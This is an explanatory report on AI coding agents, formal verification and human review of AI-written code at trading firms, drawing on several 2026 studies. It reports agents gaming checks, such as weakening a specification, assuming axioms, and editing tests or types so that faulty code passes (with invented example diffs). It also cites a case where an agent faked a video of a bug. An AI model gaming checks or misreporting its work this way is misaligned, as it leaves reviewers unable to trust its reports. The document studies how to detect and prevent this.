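Proofs now take people less effort. A programmer often knows why a system works but not how to express the argument in a form a proof tool accepts. Models can do much of that tedious work, so more people can use the tools.

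The need for checking has also grown. Minsky thinks that agents are good at reaching their immediate goal but tend to write overcomplicated code with odd bugs, and often break invariants that the surrounding code relies on. People then spend a lot of time checking this code, and a proof could do part of that work.

He also argues that agents improve with feedback, and that a type or a proof gives them more than a test can because it covers every case. His example is a data race, in which two parts of a program use the same data at the same time and at least one changes it. Tests often miss data races because the races depend on exact timing, but a type system can rule them all out.

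Minsky himself adds the caveat that models still need human guidance through a complex proof. "Every one" also holds only if nobody uses an escape hatch such as `Obj.magic`, though a firm can track these and ban them in most of its code. The post gives no measurements, and it is also a job advert for a team that Jane Street was still interviewing for at the time.

An outside test showed much of the same promise but more trouble. *Are we formal proofs yet?* (Spiwack, 2026) describes building a small SAT solver, a program that works out whether some combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Spiwack, who has a doctorate in proving programs correct, wrote the specifications and let an agent write nearly all the code and every proof in Rocq, the proof tool formerly called Coq.

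The agent was good at repairing the affected proofs when Spiwack changed the program, which is the work that has made proofs so laborious to maintain. It added missing intermediate results in other files, and when it couldn't prove something, it usually produced a useful counterexample. Spiwack thinks working this way was considerably faster than writing the program and its proofs by hand.

It was not faster than writing the program alone. The main invariant took about 50 lines, and he got it wrong at first. The proofs used perhaps a hundred times as much computing as the code, and once used up his weekly allowance by mid-afternoon. He also lost track of the proofs, which ran to over 7,000 lines in one file. That matters little as long as the tool accepts them, but he couldn't tell why some took so long or how to improve them.

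The agent also took shortcuts. It changed his specification, and it assumed statements as axioms, which a proof tool accepts without proof, instead of proving them. Once it copied the whole program to avoid proving that a reorganised version behaved the same way. This was one project by one person, who sells services in the field and calls it a small experiment. The shortcuts still matter because each one leaves a proof that the tool accepts.

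### Passing the check and missing the point

Similar shortcuts exist for each check a trading firm might use. The examples below are invented, and a tired programmer could produce any of them as easily as an agent could.

**A catch-all case.** When the agent adds `Pending_cancel`, the compiler complains about the function that counts the shares an order may still trade. The agent could silence it like this:

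```
  | Sent | Acknowledged -> quantity
- | Filled | Cancelled  -> 0
+ | _                   -> 0
```

An order awaiting cancellation now counts as zero, although the exchange may still fill it, so the program can buy past its limit, as with the partly filled order earlier. OCaml has an optional warning for catch-all cases like this, and a firm can make it an error.

**A loosened type.** The private type `quantity` stops other modules from creating a quantity without calling `create`, which checks the number. An agent writing code to read orders from a file tries `Quantity 300`, and the compiler refuses. The right repair is to call `create` and decide what to do when it returns `None`. A shorter repair deletes one word:

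```
- type quantity = private Quantity of int
+ type quantity = Quantity of int
```

All the existing code still compiles, but any module can now create an order for -300 shares. Reviewers who learnt long ago that this was impossible will still assume so when they read the code.

**An edited expect test.** While reorganising the limit check, the agent leaves out the open orders, and a test fails because the program now sends an order for 600 shares that it used to refuse. The agent can accept the new output with one command, and the test passes:

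```
-     buy 600: refuse
+     buy 600: send
```

A reviewer who reads this diff will probably question it, but is more likely to miss a change to the test's input. If the agent shortens the list of order sizes from `[400; 500; 600]` to `[400; 500]`, the last line of the output disappears and the remaining lines are correct.

**A weakened specification.** The formal proof fails too, because the faulty check does not preserve the invariant. The agent adds an assumption to the statement:

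```
  lemma limit_holds s event =
-   possible s event && s.position + s.open_buys <= s.limit
+   possible s event && s.open_buys = 0 && s.position + s.open_buys <= s.limit
    ==> ...
```

The proof now succeeds with the faulty check, because leaving out open orders makes no difference when there are none. But the statement no longer covers the case that the check gets wrong, in which the program sends a second order before the first has filled. The proof tool reports success in the same way as before.

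How often agents do such things in typed code is unclear. Wynter cites earlier work that caught agents deleting or editing failing tests, or writing the expected answers into the program. Wu and colleagues found cheating in only 2 of their 2,000 runs, even though the agents could see every test, but those agents could solve most of the problems honestly. Agents have more reason to alter a check they can't meet, so the risk is probably highest in difficult changes, where a firm most needs the check.

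### What people still have to read

All four shortcuts show up in the diff, usually as a short change, so a firm can decide in advance what reviewers must read. They have to read every change to a type, and especially to the interfaces that list what each module offers. In a specification, they have to read the definitions and assumptions as well as the main statement, and in a test, the inputs or generator as well as the expected output. They also have to read every new use of an escape hatch and every new axiom, and Rocq has a command that lists the axioms a proof depends on. Finally, they have to read changes to the build settings, because an agent can turn an error back into a warning there.

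Spiwack advises keeping the statements that matter in separate files, with hardly any proof around them, so that a change stands out. He found that they are easy to miss when scattered among thousands of lines of updated proof. A tool like Iron could then assign those files higher scrutiny than the rest.

A firm can also take away the agent's permission to change types, specifications and tests. In Wynter's experiment, the agents could read the project's rule files but not edit them. A complete ban would be impractical for types and tests, since adding a status means changing a type, but a firm could split the work into two features. People would approve the changes to types, specifications and tests in the first, and the agent would then write the code in the second without being able to edit the approved files. If the agent finds that the specification is wrong, as Spiwack's was, it has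 to bring the counterexample to a person.

This list is a minimum, because it covers only what somebody has turned into a check. Spiwack still had to read the generated code carefully, partly because his specifications did not cover how the program reached its answers. The agent sometimes chose slow methods because they were easier to prove correct. A market maker that takes too long to cancel its offers can lose money without breaking any invariant. Somebody also has to read the code that estimates a share's value, whoever wrote it, because its specification would repeat the formula in the code.

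## Human review of AI-written code

Firms developed code review for human authors, so reviewing the formula for a share's value is a different job when an agent wrote it. Reviewers normally assume that the author understands the change, can explain it, stands to lose something if it goes wrong, and writes slowly enough for colleagues to keep up. All four assumptions are doubtful for a coding agent.

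### What a reviewer can no longer assume

A programmer who spends a morning on a limit check has probably worked through several cases. If she rushes, her code also tends to look rushed, so the reviewer knows to slow down. An AI agent usually writes tidy code with comments and passing tests, whether or not the code is right.

An agent can always supply an explanation, but it may be false. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Dan Luu describes asking an agent in 2025 which change had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, the agent named a plausible change, said a test had confirmed it, and produced a video of the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu tried the same thing by hand and found that the agent had built an artificial browser environment to fake the failure.

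An agent also has no bonus or reputation to lose, but the person who gave it the task does, so a firm can at least partly restore the first three assumptions by treating her as the author. She would have to read the code before sending it to anyone else, and answer for it in review.

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers with heavy review loads at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 others there. Among respondents who had reviewed code before AI tools arrived, 49% said they now more often met authors who couldn't explain or justify a change, while 26% said less often. One interviewee had asked authors why they did something and was told that the AI did it and they left it like that. Another, who used to go easier on colleagues with a good record, said every change now needs the scrutiny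 an intern's would get.

Written descriptions have improved, though, with 47% saying that descriptions lacking the necessary context had become rarer and 20% saying they had become more common. But a good description doesn't show that anyone can answer questions about the code. A description of the faulty limit check would probably repeat the programmer's mistake by stating that the check now counts pending orders.

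### How much a team can read

Holding a person responsible for an agent's code does not change how fast the agent writes it. As an invented example of the review load, suppose ten developers together make 20 changes a week, each 150 lines long, and three people read each change at 300 lines an hour. One reading takes half an hour, so a week's reviews take 20 × 3 × 0.5 = 30 hours, or three hours per developer.

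Now suppose agents raise output tenfold. Reviews then take 300 hours a week, or 30 per developer, which leaves each developer ten hours of a 40-hour week for everything else, including telling the agents what to do. Some developers would have a heavier review load than that. If a quarter of the 200 changes touch the code that sends orders, and the same three people must split all of those reviews, each spends 25 hours a week on that code alone.

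If each developer can spare six hours a week for review, the team has 60 hours, enough for 120 readings. The firm then has to give something up:

| What the firm changes | What it takes to fit into 60 hours |
|---|---|
| Reading speed | 1,500 lines an hour |
| Readers per change | One reader for 120 changes and none for the other 80 |
| Changes reviewed | Three readers for 40 changes and none for the other 160 |
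| Number of reviewers | 50 people instead of ten |

Reviewing 1,500 lines an hour is three times the maximum speed that SmartBear recommended. Giving 40 changes a full review is the most sensible choice on the list, but it depends on somebody picking the right 40. That can be hard. A series of four small features removed the market maker's limit, and the last one mentioned neither limits nor urgent orders.

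### When one company doubled its output

A tenfold increase is a guess, but the effects of a smaller one have been measured. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineering productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a change submitted for review, and merging it adds it to the company's code.

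He and colleagues studied records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase was due to AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI tools, relative to coworkers whose use didn't change. Their main estimate is that the tools increased output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave average gains of 14% to 18%, which might be due to chance, but the researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

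The researchers describe their estimates as an upper bound, not an industry average, because the company was unusually favourable to AI. It paid for the tools without limits, had many new code repositories and had a public target. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the latter increase was not statistically significant. A trading firm whose core systems date from 2005 may therefore see a smaller increase in code changes than its managers and reviewers expect.

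The company as a whole submitted 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so the load on each reviewer doubled. In response, the company moved much of the reviewing to AI:

| Share of pull requests | Early in the period | Late in the period |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |
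| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have been able to read only a fixed amount of code carefully, and when there was more than that, they approved the rest. A reviewer may still read code carefully and approve it without a comment, but the approval doesn't show whether they did.

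The company's records show no collapse in quality. The share of pull requests that the company merged slipped from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. This is decent evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but much weaker evidence for a trading firm. A faulty change doesn't get undone until someone notices the fault, and Knight's broken Power Peg function went unnoticed for seven years. The harm to a firm also depends on the number of faults rather than their share of all changes, and the number of reverts per developer rose by 40%. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

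Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging than others of the same size by the same author, and drew about 9% more human comments. The people who reviewed AI-written code therefore seem to have worked harder. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises another study, of 278,790 review conversations, which found 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code. At He and colleagues' company, the number of rounds was the same for AI-written and other code.

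In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 56% of developers said that keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding, and 22% said it had become easier. Reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted to had become more common for 47% and less common for 19%. The researchers found no link between using AI to review and having less trouble keeping up. Developers who used it had slightly more trouble, probably because people turn to AI when reviews pile up. Only about 9% of the people invited took part, and those who felt strongly about review may have been more likely to answer.

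### Do people still read what agents write?

Open-source projects publish their reviews as well as their code, so researchers can count how often anyone reviews an AI agent's changes. The counts differ, in large part because researchers define "reviewer" differently.

Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) compared changes to the same projects over the same period in *On Autopilot?*. Of the accepted changes that a person had written with an AI system, 79% had no review or comments from anyone else, compared with 20% of changes written by people alone. The figure was 87% for AI-assisted changes by authors with no earlier code in the project, whose work ought to get the most attention. The researchers suspect that these were mostly easy changes, but they did not check.

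Yet when agents submitted changes under their own accounts, people reviewed or commented on 98.7% of them. This may reflect how reviews are counted rather than greater wariness of machines. A developer who gives an agent a task can count as an outside reviewer if the agent submits the change, but if she submits it herself, she is the author and her reading doesn't count as a review, even if she read the same code.

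Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that agents' changes got more independent review than people's if the developer who started the agent counted as a reviewer, and less if that developer counted as the author. They also found that in mid-2025 projects merged over half of agents' changes without any human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen close to 14%, the usual rate for human changes, so the 79% may already be out of date. A trading firm should count the developer who started the agent as the author, because a developer who asked for the limit check to count `pending` shares the agent's mistake about what `pending` means.

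Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, also compared changes within the same repositories. People took part in reviewing about 30% of agents' changes and about 31% of human-written ones. But of the changes that got any review, people alone reviewed 8% of the agents' and 25% of the human-written ones, and AI tools did some or all of the reviewing on the rest. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, so a person recorded as taking part in a review can be someone who typed an instruction and never judged the result.

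Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined merged changes at 224 organisations with prominent open-source AI projects. The share reviewed by another person was typically 8.1 percentage points lower among changes with signs of AI use. The gap disappeared when they weighted each contributor equally instead of each change.

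For example, suppose that Ana makes 90 changes with AI and 10 without, and colleagues review half of each kind. Ben makes 10 with AI and 90 without, and colleagues review 90% of each kind. Neither gets less review for using AI. But colleagues reviewed 45 + 9 = 54 of the 100 AI changes and 5 + 81 = 86 of the other 100. The gap arises because colleagues review a smaller share of Ana's changes, with or without AI, and she makes most of the AI changes. Weighting developers equally is therefore a fairer way to test whether reviewers treat AI code differently. A firm that wants to know how much unreviewed code is about to be used for trading should still count the changes.

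Bodkin and colleagues also found that human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen by about half since early 2024. By June 2026 they were at 36% of the earlier rate for AI changes and 46% for other changes, some of which also contain AI-written code because some AI use leaves no trace. But like SmartBear's defects per thousand lines, this rate falls when changes become more routine.

### AI reviewers

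An AI reviewer can read code as fast as an agent writes it. Wealthfront, an American online investment adviser, built its own after an engineer pasted the diff behind a known failure into an early language model and asked it to look for bugs. According to Wealthfront's *Experiments with AI Code Review* (2026), the model immediately found a missing database filter that the tests and the human reviewer had both missed. But the engineer already knew that this diff contained a bug, so the test could not show whether the model would also object to correct code.

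Wealthfront's first version had roughly that problem. The company found that a model asked to find problems will make some up if there are none, so faultless changes also got a few comments. False alarms matter because serious faults are rare. Suppose that 10 of a week's 200 changes contain a serious fault and that the AI reviewer flags 8 of them. If it also flags 30% of the 190 good changes, the developers get 65 warnings, 57 of them false, and will soon stop reading them. If it flags only 5% of the good changes, they get about 18 warnings, and nearly half are real.

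The company cut the false alarms by using two more models to check each problem the lead model flags. One looks for evidence that the problem is real, and the other looks for evidence that it isn't. The lead model then decides. Engineers rated each comment from 1 (harmful) to 5 (it prevented a bug). After the redesign, there were far fewer ones and twos and slightly more fours and fives, and most changes now get no comment. A review takes ten minutes and costs $4 on average, so reviewing 200 changes a week would cost $800.

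The ratings cover only the comments the reviewer made, not the faults it missed. Of the developers Newman and colleagues asked, 54% said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 35% said the comments were inaccurate at least half the time. One interviewee had seen authors change correct code because of an AI comment that sounded sensible. AI review may also increase the number of changes submitted. According to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026), people submitted about 8% more changes, and bots about 5% more, after open-source maintainers adopted GitHub's AI reviewer.

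A model can review a similar model's code independently only to the extent that the two miss different faults, as with people. A new copy of the same model has not seen the author's reasoning, and its answers vary between attempts, so it can catch a random slip. Luu finds that having several agents check an alleged bug separately removes many false alarms, and that giving them different perspectives removes more for the same money. But if the model takes `pending` to mean purchases, all its copies may do so. Models from different companies are probably more independent, though they have learned from much of the same public code, and Wealthfront gives no figures on how often its three models make the same mistake.

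Giving the reviewer different material probably helps more. One of Wealthfront's agents queries the company's database to see how the new code will treat existing data, and another goes through about 80 checks that engineers wrote. For the limit check, an agent could run the new line on last month's orders, find the first day when purchases and sales were both pending, and calculate what the firm would have held if only the purchases had filled.

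A firm could also use planted faults to measure how often its AI and human reviewers miss the same ones. If they miss nearly all the same faults, the AI reviewer adds almost nothing.

Wealthfront requires a person's approval but not the AI's. The company says it runs the AI review first and separates the two in time to keep them independent. If engineers can see the AI's comments, this order may make them less likely to catch what the AI missed. In the circuit-board experiment, people found fewer of the defects a robot had missed when they checked the boards after it. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 46% worried at least half the time that their review was insufficient after relying on AI. Hiding the AI's comments until the human reviewer has finished would be a simple precaution.

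### Minsky's case for review and Luu's for testing

If people can't read all the code that agents write, a firm can slow the agents down or stop relying on reading. At Bug Bash 2026, a conference on reliable software, Minsky argued that firms should use AI to make people more effective and help them understand more, rather than to replace them. He thinks review has become more important as a result, and he values expect tests partly for the same reason.

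The published summary of his talk contains no data, and the best support for his view comes from other sources. People need to understand a system to repair it, and Knight's staff increased the firm's loss by reinstalling the old code. One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues called review the main way to find out what is happening in the product, and so hesitated to let a review agent run on its own.

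Luu is comfortable releasing code that nobody has reviewed, because he saw it work during about ten years at Centaur, a small maker of computer processors. Centaur did not review code by default. Instead, about 1,000 machines ran tests around the clock for some 20 designers and 20 test engineers. People wrote almost none of the tests by hand. Most of the machines generated new random tests, similar to property tests. The rest reran every test that had ever found a bug, and each full cycle took three months. Luu says Centaur shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. He guesses that companies relying on review ship perhaps a thousand times as many per person.

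This is one man's recollection of a firm he left in 2013, but it counts against the idea that good code requires review. It doesn't show that dropping review improved anything. Luu thinks the biggest difference between Centaur and an ordinary software company was probably Centaur's career test engineers. He estimates that about 55% of effort went into testing, so a firm that skipped review without testing as heavily would lack both safeguards. Centaur's designers also asked for a review when they thought something was especially tricky.

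Today's agents don't remove the need for skilled testers. Luu finds that language models write poor tests by default. When he asks a model to write a random test generator, the generator usually finds real bugs within minutes, but it omits things that a person would include even in a hurry. He has not managed to build a system of agents that improves its own tests without outside feedback, such as users' complaints or the results of a gradual release. People at his current company still review the fixes his agents produce.

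For a trading firm, it matters most whether somebody can state the right answer in advance. A processor has a published definition of what every instruction must do, so a computer can check millions of random cases. The limit check has its invariant, so Luu's method would probably beat three reviewers there, if somebody makes sure the random events include sales. The share's estimated value can only be tested against the market. Luu says people have often told him his methods won't work for some kind of software, and that they have worked every time he tried. But he relies on feedback from released software to close the gaps in his testing, and a trading firm would get that feedback as losses, even in a small pilot.

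### What supervisors require

A European trading firm couldn't fully adopt Luu's approach, because it must have a person review material changes, whoever or whatever wrote them. When an agent wrote the code, it makes sense for the firm's record of changes to name the person who gave it the task, since she is the one who can answer for it.

In 2026, American bank supervisors revised their guidance on model risk, which covers the calculations that banks rely on, for example to price a contract. Bodkin and colleagues quote the revised text as stating that generative and agentic AI models are "not within the scope of this guidance". That exclusion is about AI systems that a bank uses as models. The guidance still covers a pricing formula that an agent wrote, so a bank would be unwise to treat AI-written pricing code as exempt.

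Bodkin and colleagues consider approval of AI-written work meaningless unless the approver understands it, and they propose a test of that understanding for companies that develop advanced AI. Independent auditors pick a piece of work at short notice and question the people responsible, who may not use AI to answer. If nobody can explain the code's design and behaviour, the company must pause every release that depends on it. When one piece of work in ten would fail, the auditors need 22 audits for a 90% chance of finding at least one failure, because 0.9²² is about 0.1.

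Nobody has tried this yet. With four people in each 90-minute meeting, 22 audits would take 132 hours of staff time. A trading firm could start much smaller, with a colleague picking one approved change each week and asking the approver a question or two about it. For the limit check, the colleague might ask what the firm would hold if every pending purchase went through and no sale did.
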